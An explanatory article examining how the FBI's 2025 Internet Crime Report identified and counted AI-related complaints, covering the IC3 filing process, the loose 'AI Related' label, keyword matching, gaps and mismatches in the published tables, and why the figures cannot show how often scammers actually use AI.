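# How the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report counted AI-related complaints

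## What is the IC3, and what does its annual report count?

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the office through which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of internet crime from the public. Every year the FBI publishes how many complaints IC3 received and how much money the victims reported losing. It released the report on 2025 on 6 April 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). For the first time, the tables counted complaints that refer to artificial intelligence (AI), listing 22,364 complaints with losses of $893,346,472.

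IC3 opened in May 2000. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 49,711 complaints for 2001, with losses of $17.8 million. IC3 now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day and has received more than 10 million in total. According to an IC3 leaflet, its staff look for new kinds of crime, combine related complaints into referrals for police forces in the United States and abroad, alert banks to fraudulent transfers, and publish warnings. They do not investigate crimes themselves.

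Anyone who believes that a cyber-enabled crime has affected them may file a complaint, according to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Filers may live outside the United States and may file on behalf of someone else. IC3 uses "cyber-enabled" for any illegal activity that relies on cyber-related means, and it treats almost all telephone calls as using internet technology, so a scam conducted entirely by phone qualifies. On its home page, IC3 encourages people to file even if they are unsure whether their case belongs with IC3. The complaints therefore involve many kinds of activity, including fake investments, online shops that never deliver, harassment, stolen personal data and ransomware (malicious software that blocks a computer until the victim pays).

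### Filing a complaint

Suppose scammers use AI to make a deepfake video of a famous investor recommending a trading site. A woman sees the video, sends the site $40,000 in cryptocurrency, and cannot get the money back. She reports the crime through IC3's online form, which has seven steps.

In the first step, she says whether she is the person affected. A relative filing for her would answer no and add his own contact details. The second step covers the complainant, IC3's word for the person or business affected by the crime. She must give her address, telephone number and email address, and say whether she is 17 or younger. Businesses answer further questions.

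In the third step, she must say whether she sent or lost money and, if so, enter the total. She can then list up to ten transactions, according to *Report Fraud to the FBI*, a filing guide that the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime issued in February 2026. For a cryptocurrency payment, the form has fields for the type of coin, the sending and receiving wallet addresses, and the transaction ID.

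In the fourth step she can enter any names, telephone numbers, email addresses or websites she has for the "subject", meaning the suspected offender, or leave the step blank. In the fifth she describes what happened in at most 3,500 characters, somewhat under 600 words. The sixth has space for technical material such as email headers, and a question about whether she is updating an earlier complaint. In the seventh she types her name as a signature and affirms that her information is true to the best of her knowledge. A false statement can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

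The June 2026 text of the form contains no question about AI, and the Office for Victims of Crime mentions none in its guide to the seven steps. Both documents date from 2026, however, and the guide does not name every optional field, so they do not settle what the form asked in 2025. *Consumer Protection* (2025), published that April by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that IC3 had no preset field even for the type of scam and relied on victims to explain it in the open description. It is therefore very likely that nobody who filed in 2025 was asked about AI.

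The woman in the example would have to mention the deepfake herself, probably in the description. But the Office for Victims of Crime tells filers that transaction details and the scammer's contact information matter most, and that a long account of the scam is not helpful. She also cannot attach the video, because IC3 accepts no attachments and tells complainants to keep the evidence themselves. Unless she includes a link that still works, IC3's staff have only her written account of the video.

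### What happens to the complaint

A complainant cannot cancel a complaint after submitting it, and has to file another one to add new information. IC3 analysts review and research complaints and pass them to law enforcement and partner agencies, which decide for themselves whether to investigate. GAO's *Cybercrime* (2023) reports that the analysts may also search public sources for more about a suspect.

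For a few complaints, IC3's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze the money before it can be moved on. The FBI reports that in 2025 the team did this in 3,900 incidents, in which criminals had tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and that banks froze $679 million.

In Appendix C of the report, which explains the data, the FBI writes that analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply a crime type and an adjusted loss, which are important for the annual statistics. IC3 makes a stronger statement in its answers to the public, where it tells complainants that an analyst will review what they send. The FBI does not publish the share of complaints that an analyst has read.

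The crime type is a single category, such as investment fraud, extortion or identity theft. Victims used to choose it from a menu, but FBI officials told GAO that most victims chose the wrong one, which could send a complaint to the wrong place for investigation. So analysts now choose the category based on what the victim wrote. Officials said a new menu for scam types would be technically possible, but analysts would still have to check the answers.

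Each complaint has only one crime type, even if it fits several. For example, if a supposed lover persuades someone to put money into a fake fund, the case fits the definitions of both romance fraud and investment fraud, but it is counted under only one. This keeps the rows of the crime-type table from overlapping. Analysts can also add descriptors to a complaint, such as the AI label, to identify the tool or medium of the crime.

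The FBI's table of complaints by crime type leaves out about 240,000 of the complaints received in 2025, or 24 percent. Its 26 categories add up to 768,452 complaints, against a published total of 1,008,597, and the FBI does not explain the gap. The missing complaints cannot just be cases that fit no category, because the table has an "Other" row for those. One possibility is that no analyst classified them. The gap in losses is under 3 percent, with the rows adding up to $20.295 billion of the $20.877 billion total. The unlisted complaints therefore average about $2,400 each, far less than the average for all complaints. That would make sense if analysts gave priority to cases with large losses, but the FBI does not say in the report that they did.

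### Adjusted loss

The loss figures in the annual report are adjusted losses, the amounts IC3 records after its analysts' review. They can differ from the amounts complainants entered. FBI officials told GAO that analysts check these amounts because many complainants may enter a higher loss to get attention faster, or overstate it by accident.

The FBI publishes some of the rules for the adjustment but not a formula. Analysts remove duplicate losses as far as they can, since one person may file several complaints about the same crime. They convert foreign currencies into dollars when possible. For ransomware, they leave out lost business, wages, time and equipment, and the cost of outside repair work. The FBI calls the ransomware figure artificially low because of these exclusions and because some organizations report no loss.

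The FBI notes that its loss figures for recovery scams, in which a criminal offers to retrieve money that a victim has already lost, may include the money from the earlier scam. It also does not say whether analysts subtract funds that a bank has frozen or returned. If the woman in the example got half of her $40,000 back, a reader could not tell from the report whether the total includes $40,000 or $20,000 for her case.

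### Counts that can change

The complaint count can still include duplicates after duplicate losses are removed. The FBI warns that a person who files more than once may create a duplicate, and that its state figures are based on the number of complaints, not people. A million complaints therefore come from somewhat fewer than a million people, though how many fewer is unknown.

Complainants do not have to give an age range, and the FBI excludes complaints without one from its tables by age. The six age groups for 2025 add up to 789,768 complaints, about 78 percent of the total. The count of 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 or over is therefore a minimum.

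The FBI also describes all its statistics as an assessment at one point in time, because a crime type or loss may change as analysts or investigators learn more. The report itself seems to contain an example, in its two sets of 2025 figures for people aged 60 or over. One set has 21,333 complaints of tech support fraud and 349 of threats of violence, while the other has 21,334 and 348. The losses also differ by exactly $149,200 in each category, in opposite directions. Apparently the crime type of a single complaint changed after one table was prepared and before the other was, and its loss was moved to the new category. The effect on the totals is trivial, but it shows that the categories are judgments that analysts can revise.

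### The totals for 2025

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17 percent from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses rose 26 percent to $20.877 billion.

The FBI gives an average loss of $20,699, which is the total loss divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. Few losses are close to this average. The following table shows how far some of the large categories differ from it. The last column is calculated from the FBI's figures.

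| Crime type | Complaints | Adjusted loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122.5 million | $1,374 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8,648.6 million | $118,500 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1,314.9 million | $19,493 |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2,134.7 million | $44,664 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,046.6 million | $123,005 |

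Phishing and spoofing use unsolicited messages or calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, to request personal data or passwords. They are the most common type of complaint but account for only about 1 percent of losses. In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a company's email or other communications to redirect its payments. Investment fraud accounts for 41 percent of all losses, so any category that includes many investment complaints will show large losses.

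The FBI also gives a combined figure for cyber-enabled fraud, which it defines as the use of the internet or other technology to commit fraud. In 2025 such fraud accounted for 452,868 complaints (45 percent of all complaints) and $17.697 billion in losses (85 percent of all losses). The figure seems to exclude phishing, because extortion tops the FBI's list of the five most common types of cyber-enabled fraud with fewer than half as many complaints as phishing.

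The fraud totals for 2023 and 2025 are hard to compare because they probably cover different sets of crimes. For 2023, FBI officials gave GAO an estimate of more than 589,000 scam-related complaints, with losses of $10.55 billion. The 2025 count of frauds is almost a quarter lower, even though complaints of investment fraud, tech support fraud and government impersonation were all rising.

All of these numbers are based on what people told the FBI. A complaint is an allegation, and it enters the statistics whether or not any agency later opens a case, identifies an offender or confirms the loss. Complaints come from people who recognized that something had happened to them, knew of IC3 or heard of it from the police or a bank, and filled in the form, so the complainants are not a representative sample of the population. Most victims of consumer fraud never report it to the authorities. Even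 for crimes that people do report, IC3's database gives only what GAO called a "partial picture", because it leaves out incidents that reach law enforcement by other routes, such as a ransomware attack that a company reports directly to an FBI field office.

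## How was a complaint marked as AI-related?

IC3 marked a complaint "AI Related" if the complaint referred to artificial intelligence, even if it did not show that the offender had used AI. "AI Related" is one of IC3's three descriptors, which the FBI defines in Appendix B of its report.

### The definition

According to Appendix B, a descriptor "relates to the medium or tool used to facilitate crime". IC3 uses descriptors only for tracking and can add one only after a complaint has a crime type. The full definition of "AI Related" is "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)."

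The general description does not quite match the definition, because the description is about AI as a tool the criminal used, whereas the definition is about references to AI in the complaint. A victim may mention AI when the criminal used none, or leave it out when the criminal did use it. The label is best understood as recording a mention, because the definition is more specific than the description and the FBI heads its tables of these complaints "AI References".

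The woman in the earlier example lost $40,000 in cryptocurrency. IC3 would probably classify her complaint as investment fraud. If she mentioned the deepfake video, IC3 could add "AI Related", and it could add "Cryptocurrency" because of how she paid. Her $40,000 would then appear in three rows of the FBI's loss table.

"AI Related" is therefore a label added to complaints of other crime types, not a crime type itself. It appears under all 26 types, from investment fraud to botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The $893 million in losses from these complaints is already part of the $20.877 billion total, so adding the two would count the money twice. Adding the AI and cryptocurrency figures would also double-count, because 7,623 complaints, with losses of $659 million, have both labels.

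The FBI defines "Cryptocurrency" in almost the same way, as "some reference to virtual currency", and counts 181,565 such complaints. But victims are much better able to report cryptocurrency than AI. People who pay in cryptocurrency know it, and the complaint form has questions about the details. Victims usually cannot see what software a scammer used, and the form very likely had no question about it. The cryptocurrency label does not prove that a victim paid, because someone who ignores a blackmail email demanding bitcoin can still report the demand, which is a reference to virtual currency.

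The third descriptor, "Crimes Against Children", covers the sexual abuse or exploitation of complainants aged 17 or younger. IC3 can also apply it when an older person reports such a crime on a child's behalf. Of the 7,239 complaints with this label, 5,200 came from complainants aged 17 or younger. The label identifies a type of crime and victim, not a medium or tool, so the FBI evidently does not strictly follow its general description of descriptors. This is another reason not to assume that AI was a tool of the crime in every complaint marked "AI Related".

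### Statements and keywords

According to Shadow AI Watch, a website about AI governance, the FBI told the technology news site The Register that it identifies these complaints from what the victims state and from keywords they may use "throughout the complaint". The FBI added that the number could be higher.

This fits the definition in Appendix B, since both depend on what the complainant wrote. The statement adds that IC3 looks for keywords, but neither Shadow AI Watch nor the FBI's report lists them.

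The choice of keywords could change the count considerably. Victims may write "deepfake", "cloned voice", "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or "computer-generated" without writing "AI". A search for only "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would miss those complaints. Adding "bot" or "fake video" would find more of them, but would also bring in complaints about ordinary automated calls and footage edited by hand.

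The phrase "throughout the complaint" suggests that IC3 searches more than the description of the crime. The form also has fields for the suspect's name, email address and website. A crude search of every field for the letters "AI" could match a web address ending in ".ai", even if the crime didn't involve AI. Whether IC3 excludes such matches is unknown.

### Other wordings in the FBI's report

The FBI's chapter on these complaints has the title "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime", which already goes further than the definition. Within the chapter, the wording changes from one kind of scam to the next. Taken literally, the phrases would mean different things:

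| FBI's wording | What it describes | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-related information" | All complaints with the label, $893 million | The complainant reported something to do with AI |
| "reported AI-nexus" | Investment fraud, $632 million | The complainant reported a connection between AI and the scam |
| "likely AI-nexus" | Confidence and romance fraud, $19 million | Someone judged a connection with AI to be probable |
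| "involving AI" | Business email compromise, $30 million | AI played a part in the scam |
| "AI-involved" | Employment fraud, almost $13 million | AI played a part in the scam |

The amounts for all four crime types match the rows of a single table, "AI References by Complaint Loss". For example, the romance figure is the $19,041,653 in that table's row for confidence and romance fraud. The FBI describes no separate test for any of the four, though a reader might conclude that analysts had assessed how likely AI use was in the romance complaints and confirmed it in the business email cases. The safest reading is that each amount is the total loss in complaints of that type that mention AI.

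The text beside the "almost $13 million" figure for employment fraud seems to describe a different crime. The FBI writes about job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, generally to access a company's computer network, and notes that these cases do not seem to involve large losses. But Appendix B defines employment fraud as a crime against people who believe they have a legitimate job and lose money or launder it. The figure comes from the employment row of the table, so much of it is probably money that job seekers lost.

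The chapter also gives a figure of over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. The FBI doesn't describe this amount as AI-related or list it separately in the tables, so it could cover all distress scams or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

Some later accounts overstate the evidence. Shadow AI Watch describes the $632 million as losses from investment scams with a "confirmed" AI component, although the FBI wrote "reported". PPC Land, a marketing news site, uses the phrase "AI-referenced fraud", which is closer to the definition, but the AI-related label also covers complaints of harassment and threats, which need not involve fraud.

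### What the FBI has not explained

The FBI's report does not make clear whether a person or a computer program adds the AI label. Appendix C states that analysts apply "descriptive data, such as crime type and adjusted loss", which may or may not include descriptors. The rule that a crime type must come first seems to describe a menu on an analyst's screen, but software can search almost 3,000 complaints a day for keywords far more easily than people can.

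The published tables give some reason to suspect that software was involved. Under the rule, every complaint marked "AI Related" should have a crime type, but the rows of the FBI's table of AI references add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. If the rest have no crime type, they must have been marked some other way, perhaps through an automatic search of all complaints. But the FBI may have left them out of the table for an unrelated reason. Software could also find the keywords and an analyst then decide whether to mark the complaint.

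The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses, but this is unlikely to show how complaints were marked as AI-related. The 2025 inventory lists 50 uses at the FBI, up from 19 the year before, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Outside experts told FedScoop that the entries were vague. According to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, the FBI's uses include summarizing and triage, and the department has merged some widely used tools into department-wide entries. It has also withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

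The inventory is also out of date. The FBI had approved 139 uses of AI by August 2026, according to its chief AI officer, quoted in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). An FBI spokesperson said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory. Even a complete inventory might not help, because a simple keyword search does not require AI and so might not be listed.

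The FBI has used software to sort tips from the public in a separate system, the Threat Intake Processing System. An older Department of Justice inventory describes algorithms that score these tips so that staff see the most urgent ones first. FedScoop reported that documents about the tool mention mistakes it can make. The FBI has combined automatic sorting with human review before, but this does not show how IC3 labels complaints.

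The FBI does not describe any check on whether the offender in a marked complaint used AI, and the definition of an AI-related complaint does not require one. Analysts could follow a link or search public sources, but without attachments they will often have no recording or video to examine.

The FBI publishes no error rate for the label, and it would need two kinds of evidence to produce a full one. Someone could check whether IC3 follows its own definition by rereading a sample of complaints, both with and without the label, to see which ones mention AI. To check whether offenders used AI, investigators would need evidence from the crimes themselves, such as a recording or a scammer's computer. That evidence would make it possible to estimate the label's precision, the share of labeled complaints in which the offender did use AI. It would also help to estimate recall, the share of all complaints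 about AI-enabled crime that IC3 labeled. Both could be low even if IC3 followed its definition perfectly.

The FBI says it did not record the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, but it also does not say when in 2025 labelling began or whether IC3 went back over complaints it had already received.

### Four invented complaints

The following cases are invented, so we know facts about them that IC3 would not. The third column applies the definition in Appendix B literally.

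| What happened | What the victim wrote | Does the label apply? | Did the offender use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller used a clone of a young woman's voice to ask her father for bail money. He phoned her, found she was safe, and paid nothing. | "They used AI to copy my daughter's voice." | Yes | Yes |
| A scammer had a chatbot write months of love messages to a widow, who believed a man was writing them. She sent $15,000. | "I met a man online and he kept asking for money." | No | Yes |
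| A website offered an "AI trading bot". There was no bot, and staff typed in false profits by hand. A customer lost $25,000. | "The AI trading bot would not let me withdraw." | Yes | No |
| A recruiter's lips did not match his voice on a video call. The applicant paid him $900 for equipment that never came. | "I think he may have been a deepfake." | Yes, if "deepfake" counts as a reference to AI | Unknown |

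The father's complaint counts as AI-related because he wrote that the voice was a clone. If he had written only that someone pretended to be his daughter, the complaint would contain no reference to AI, even though he knew about the clone. His complaint raises the FBI's count by one but doesn't add to the losses, because he lost no money.

A keyword search would find nothing in the widow's complaint. If she had copied some of the messages into her description, an analyst might suspect a chatbot, but she would not have reported one herself. If police later arrested the scammer and found the chatbot account, IC3 could perhaps add the label then, since its data can change as investigations proceed. It is unclear whether a police discovery would count as "information reported".

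The general description of a descriptor and the definition of "AI Related" lead to different answers for the trading bot. An analyst who followed the general description would leave the label off, because AI was the bait and not a tool the scammers used. Under the definition, the customer's mention of AI is enough, so the full $25,000 counts toward AI-related losses. In practice, an analyst probably couldn't tell whether AI was a tool or only the bait, because the customer still believes the bot exists.

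The job applicant is only guessing that the recruiter was a deepfake, since a poor internet connection could also explain his lips. The definition does not require her to be sure, and a keyword search would find "deepfake" whether she wrote "he was" or "he may have been". It would also find the word in "I don't think he was a deepfake". An analyst might reasonably leave that last complaint unmarked, although it does contain a reference to AI. If IC3 marks the applicant's complaint, it adds one to the count, as the father's does, and $900 to the losses.

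## What did the AI-related complaints report, and do the tables add up?

AI-related complaints made up 2.2 percent of the complaints IC3 received in 2025 and 4.3 percent of the losses. Investment fraud accounted for 71 percent of AI-related losses, with $632.0 million lost across 4,356 complaints. The subjects of the other complaints are less clear, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. The FBI prints counts and losses for these complaints but almost no shares or averages, so the percentages, averages and sums that follow are calculated from its tables.

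### Crime types

The table below lists the largest crime types among the AI-related complaints, plus business email compromise and copyright, which had few complaints but large losses. The percentages show the AI-related share of each crime type. For example, 6.0 percent of all investment complaints had the AI label.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of losses of this type |
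|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Harassment/stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
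| Non-payment/non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Tech/customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Copyright and counterfeit | 63 | 2.6% | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

About one in 17 investment fraud complaints has the AI label, the highest share of any crime type. In its chapter on AI, the FBI highlights investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives. But it counts only about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs of any kind in 2025, with losses of $160 million. Even if every one of those complaints mentioned AI, their losses would make up only about a quarter of the $632 million.

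Extortion had the second-most complaints, but losses were small, at about $1,700 per complaint. The FBI does not say what role AI had in these cases. Some may involve fake sexual images, since IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) in 2025. The AI chapter also links to an FBI warning about criminals who alter photos or videos to convince a family that they have kidnapped a relative.

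"AI fraud" is too narrow a name for what the FBI counted. Extortion, harassment and threats of violence account for 2,622 complaints, which is 19 percent of those with a listed crime type but less than 1 percent of the losses. *New FBI Report* (2026), from the older people's organization AARP, describes the $893 million as losses tied to "AI-related scams". That description is roughly accurate for the losses, but it would not fit the 22,364 complaints as a whole.

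### Average losses

AI-related complaints have an average loss of $39,946, nearly double the $20,699 average for all complaints. The main reason is investment fraud, which usually involves large losses and makes up 19 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,510 for AI-related complaints and $13,070 for all complaints.

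Suppose AI-related complaints kept their high share of investment cases but had only ordinary losses, $118,500 for each investment complaint and $13,070 for each of the others. Their average loss would then be about $33,600, so the mix of crimes alone would produce about two thirds of the difference. Most of the remaining third comes from larger losses within investment fraud, where AI-related complaints average $145,097.

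The larger investment losses do not show that AI made the scams more profitable, because people who lost a lot may write longer, more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. Analysts may also read complaints about large losses more closely.

In some other crime types, AI-related complaints have a lower average loss than all complaints of that type. The average is about $30,400 against $40,100 in confidence and romance fraud, and about $33,900 against $44,700 in tech support fraud. Scams that victims connect with AI therefore don't seem to be more costly in general.

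A few very large losses can also make up most of the total in a row with few complaints. The 63 AI-related complaints about copyright and counterfeit goods have losses of $10.1 million, or about $160,000 each, while the other 2,323 complaints of that type average about $7,100. A single complaint claiming $9 million could account for most of this difference. A few large losses could also have raised the average for the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise, which is about $224,000.

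The FBI does not publish the median or largest loss for AI-related complaints, figures that would help readers judge how unusual the biggest cases are. It reports that 18,589 cryptocurrency complainants lost more than $100,000 each, but gives no such figure for AI.

### Employment and distress scams

The cryptocurrency figures are further evidence that the $12.6 million for employment fraud is mostly money lost by job seekers, not by employers deceived by fake applicants. Across all employment complaints, with or without the AI label, 79 percent of the losses involved cryptocurrency. Scammers often have individuals pay in cryptocurrency, but an employer would have little reason to use it when hiring a fake applicant. Some employers' complaints may be counted under "Data Breach" instead, which had 60 AI-related complaints with $4.3 million in losses. The FBI uses that heading to discuss North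 Korean workers who trick companies into hiring them for remote technology jobs.

AARP's example of the crimes behind the $893 million in AI-related losses is a well-known one, voice cloning in "family in distress" calls. The FBI reports over $5 million in losses from distress scams. Even if all of that came from voice-cloned calls, it would be only about 0.6 percent of the AI-related total.

### Complaints missing from the crime-type table

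The 13,496 AI-related complaints with a listed crime type have losses of $798,559,009. That leaves 8,868 complaints and $94,787,463 without a listed crime type, or 40 percent of the complaints and 11 percent of the losses. The FBI's other breakdowns have similar gaps, although their size varies:

| Group | All complaints | Missing from the crime-type rows | Share missing | Losses missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
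| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 240,145 | 24% | About $582 million |
| AI-related | 22,364 | 8,868 | 40% | $94.8 million |
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | 17,340 | 10% | $165.4 million |
| Aged 60 or over | 201,266 | 33,779 | 17% | About $277 million |
| Aged 17 or younger | 13,168 | 537 | 4% | $500 |

IC3's state tables suggest that many of the missing complaints belong in a row called "No Lead Value", which the national tables lack. In IC3's 2025 table for Alabama, this row has 1,128 complaints and no losses. The web page does not name the state, but its figures for people over 60 match the FBI's figures for Alabama to the dollar. With the extra row, the crime types add up to 9,934 complaints, two fewer than the FBI's total for the state, and the losses agree to within a dollar. A separate IC3 table for people over 60 in Alabama has 72 complaints in the same row and adds up exactly.

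The tables do not define "No Lead Value", but it probably means that a complaint has too little information for investigators to use. According to SC Media's *FBI fielded roughly $2.7 billion worth of Internet crime complaints in 2018* (2019), complaints too incomplete to categorize were the fourth most common group in the FBI's report on 2018. The "No Lead Value" row is older than the AI label, since it appears in an earlier IC3 state table with 1,554 complaints and no losses.

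The national figures also fit this explanation. Comparing the FBI's totals with its tables by age shows that about half of the complaints without an age group have no listed crime type, versus 17 percent of those with an age group. People who leave their age blank probably also leave out other information.

This may also explain how complaints with no listed crime type could have the AI label, even though IC3 can add a descriptor only after choosing a crime type. The Alabama table lists "No Lead Value" among the crime types. If IC3's system also treats it as one, those complaints could get the label. For example, someone might write only "An AI voice called me", without giving a telephone number or reporting a loss. IC3 could mark the complaint "AI Related" and "No Lead Value", and the FBI would include it in the 22,364 but leave it out of the published rows. This is an inference, since the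 FBI has not explained the gap.

If the explanation is correct, complaints without a listed crime type were about twice as likely as the others to have the AI label (3.7 percent versus 1.8 percent). Vague complaints may mention AI more often. The difference could also arise if software searched every complaint for keywords, including those that analysts had set aside as too incomplete to use.

However, the "No Lead Value" row cannot explain the $94.8 million in losses from the missing AI-related complaints, because it has no losses in any of the three state tables. Alabama is also not typical, because its row contains only 11 percent of the state's complaints, less than half the national share without a listed crime type. Other complaints must have losses but no listed crime type. Analysts may not have classified them by the time the FBI prepared the tables.

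### Cryptocurrency

The FBI gives two different figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. Its AI tables list 7,623 complaints, with losses of $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency tables list 8,712, with losses of $741.6 million. The figures should match, because a complaint with both labels belongs in both counts.

The difference is 1,089 complaints and $82.9 million. This would happen if the AI tables covered only complaints with a listed crime type, while the AI row in the cryptocurrency tables covered every complaint with both the AI and cryptocurrency labels. The same assumption would explain the 8,868 complaints missing from the AI table. The FBI does not state either rule, so this too is an inference.

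The numbers are consistent with the inference. The extra 1,089 complaints and their losses fit within the 8,868 AI-related complaints and $94.8 million in losses that have no listed crime type. They also fit within the 17,340 cryptocurrency complaints and $165.4 million in losses missing from the rows of the cryptocurrency tables.

The FBI's figures for older people show a similar difference. The FBI counts 42,271 cryptocurrency complaints from people aged 60 or over in its chapter on that age group, but 44,555 in its cryptocurrency chapter. The smaller number could again cover only complaints with a listed crime type.

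If the inference is right, 1,089 of the missing AI-related complaints involve cryptocurrency, with an average loss of about $76,000. That is not far below the $86,400 average for AI-related cryptocurrency complaints with a listed type. The other 7,779 average about $1,500, which would make sense if most had no reported loss. Many of the 1,089 could be investment frauds that analysts had not yet classified, in which case the $632 million for investment fraud would be too low.

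Another possible explanation is that the FBI may have prepared the chapters at different times, as crime types and labels can change. The FBI also seems to combine two labels in its cryptocurrency figures. On IC3's Alabama page, the losses listed under "Cryptocurrency" and "Cryptocurrency Wallet" add up exactly to the FBI's single cryptocurrency figure for the state. If the chapters combined these labels differently, their figures would not match.

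If the inference is right, the larger figure is the better one to compare with all 22,364 AI-related complaints. By that measure, cryptocurrency was involved in 39 percent of those complaints and 83 percent of their losses, compared with 18 percent and 54 percent for all complaints in the report.

The larger figure also implies that most of the AI-related investment losses involved cryptocurrency. AI-related complaints without a cryptocurrency label had combined losses of about $152 million. Even if all of that came from investment fraud, the other $480 million or so of the $632 million in investment losses would have to involve cryptocurrency.

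### Age

People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 AI-related complaints (14 percent of all AI-related complaints) and reported losses of $352.5 million (39 percent of AI-related losses). Their average loss was about $112,000 per AI-related complaint, compared with $38,500 for all complaints from this age group.

Older people may be about as likely as anyone else to mention AI, even though they filed 20 percent of all complaints and only 14 percent of the AI-related ones. The FBI's AI count for older people may leave out complaints without a listed crime type, as its cryptocurrency count for them seems to. If so, their 3,143 AI-related complaints should be compared with the 13,496 that have a listed crime type, not with all 22,364. Older people would then account for 23 percent of the AI-related complaints, close to their 22 percent share of all complaints with a listed crime type, and for 44 percent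 of the AI-related losses.

The Alabama figures also suggest little difference. People over 60 filed 20 percent of the state's AI-related complaints (38 of 191) and 21 percent of its complaints overall. They reported $5.5 million of the $6.7 million in AI-related losses, but with only 38 complaints, one or two large cases could account for much of that.

Complainants aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints, with losses of $126,391, an average of about $356. These were 2.7 percent of all complaints from that age group, slightly more than the 2.2 percent for all ages. Money is a poor measure of the harm in many of these cases. Across all ages, 214 AI-related complaints were also labeled "Crimes Against Children", with combined losses under $10,000.

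The FBI does not give AI figures for people aged 18 to 59, and readers cannot work them out by subtraction because some complainants did not give an age.

### Errors and corrections

Elsewhere, the FBI's report puts Oregon's cryptocurrency losses at $545.9 million but the state's losses from all complaints at only $193.2 million. Cryptocurrency losses are part of the total, so they cannot exceed it. Leaving out unclassified complaints cannot explain this contradiction.

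There is also a smaller mismatch in the losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI gives as $7.228 billion in one place and $7.278 billion in another, both for 61,559 complaints. This could be a one-digit typo.

The FBI does not appear to have corrected the AI figures. Copies of its report from 8 April 2026, two days after publication, and from July have the same AI tables and the same figures for the youngest and oldest complainants. IC3's leaflet also repeats the report's losses for the ten costliest crime types. The report's main tables and AI chapter have the same totals for AI-related complaints and losses, so the inconsistencies affect only the breakdown of the AI-related complaints.

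## How much AI-enabled fraud do victims fail to mention?

The FBI argues that its figures may understate the role of AI because "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". As evidence, its chapter on AI compares the $632 million lost in AI-related investment complaints with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams.

Some news sites repeated the argument in stronger terms. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* says the gap suggests that most victims cannot recognize AI's part in the crime. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) uses the same comparison to call the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling".

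The FBI may well be right that victims fail to notice much of the AI used against them, but the comparison does not show this, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had never used AI.

### The gap in investment fraud

Only 6 percent of investment complaints have the AI label. If all of those labels are correct, then recall, the share of AI-enabled cases that IC3 marked, depends on how many of the other complaints also involved AI. The calculation below shows recall for several possible numbers.

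| Investment complaints in which the scammer used AI | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,356 | 100% |
| 25% | 18,246 | 24% |
| 50% | 36,492 | 12% |
| 75% | 54,738 | 8% |
| 100% | 72,984 | 6% |

Every row fits the FBI's figures equally well, from the 6 percent row, where victims missed nothing, to the 100 percent row, where they missed almost everything. Recall for investment fraud is at least 6 percent if all the labels are right, but it could be lower if some are wrong. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how often investment scammers use AI, and the FBI gives no such figure.

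Even if scammers used AI in most of these cases, some victims whose complaints lack the AI label may have noticed the AI. They may have left it out of the complaint or described it in words that IC3's keywords did not cover.

The FBI's conclusion would be much stronger with evidence from outside its own tables that scammers commonly use AI and that the people they target cannot detect it.

### What a victim could notice

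The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public warning from December 2024, lists 17 ways criminals use generative AI. Five involve text, seven images, two cloned voices and three video. The FBI does not say how common any of them is. The table below covers the main ones. The last column is a judgment about what a typical victim could find out and does not come from the FBI.

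| Use of AI | What reaches the victim | Could the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing messages to many people quickly | One fluent conversation | Rarely |
| Translating messages | English without the usual mistakes | Hardly ever |
| Writing text for fake investment websites | A professional-looking site | Hardly ever |
| Making profile pictures and private photos | Pictures of a stranger | Only if the picture has a visible flaw |
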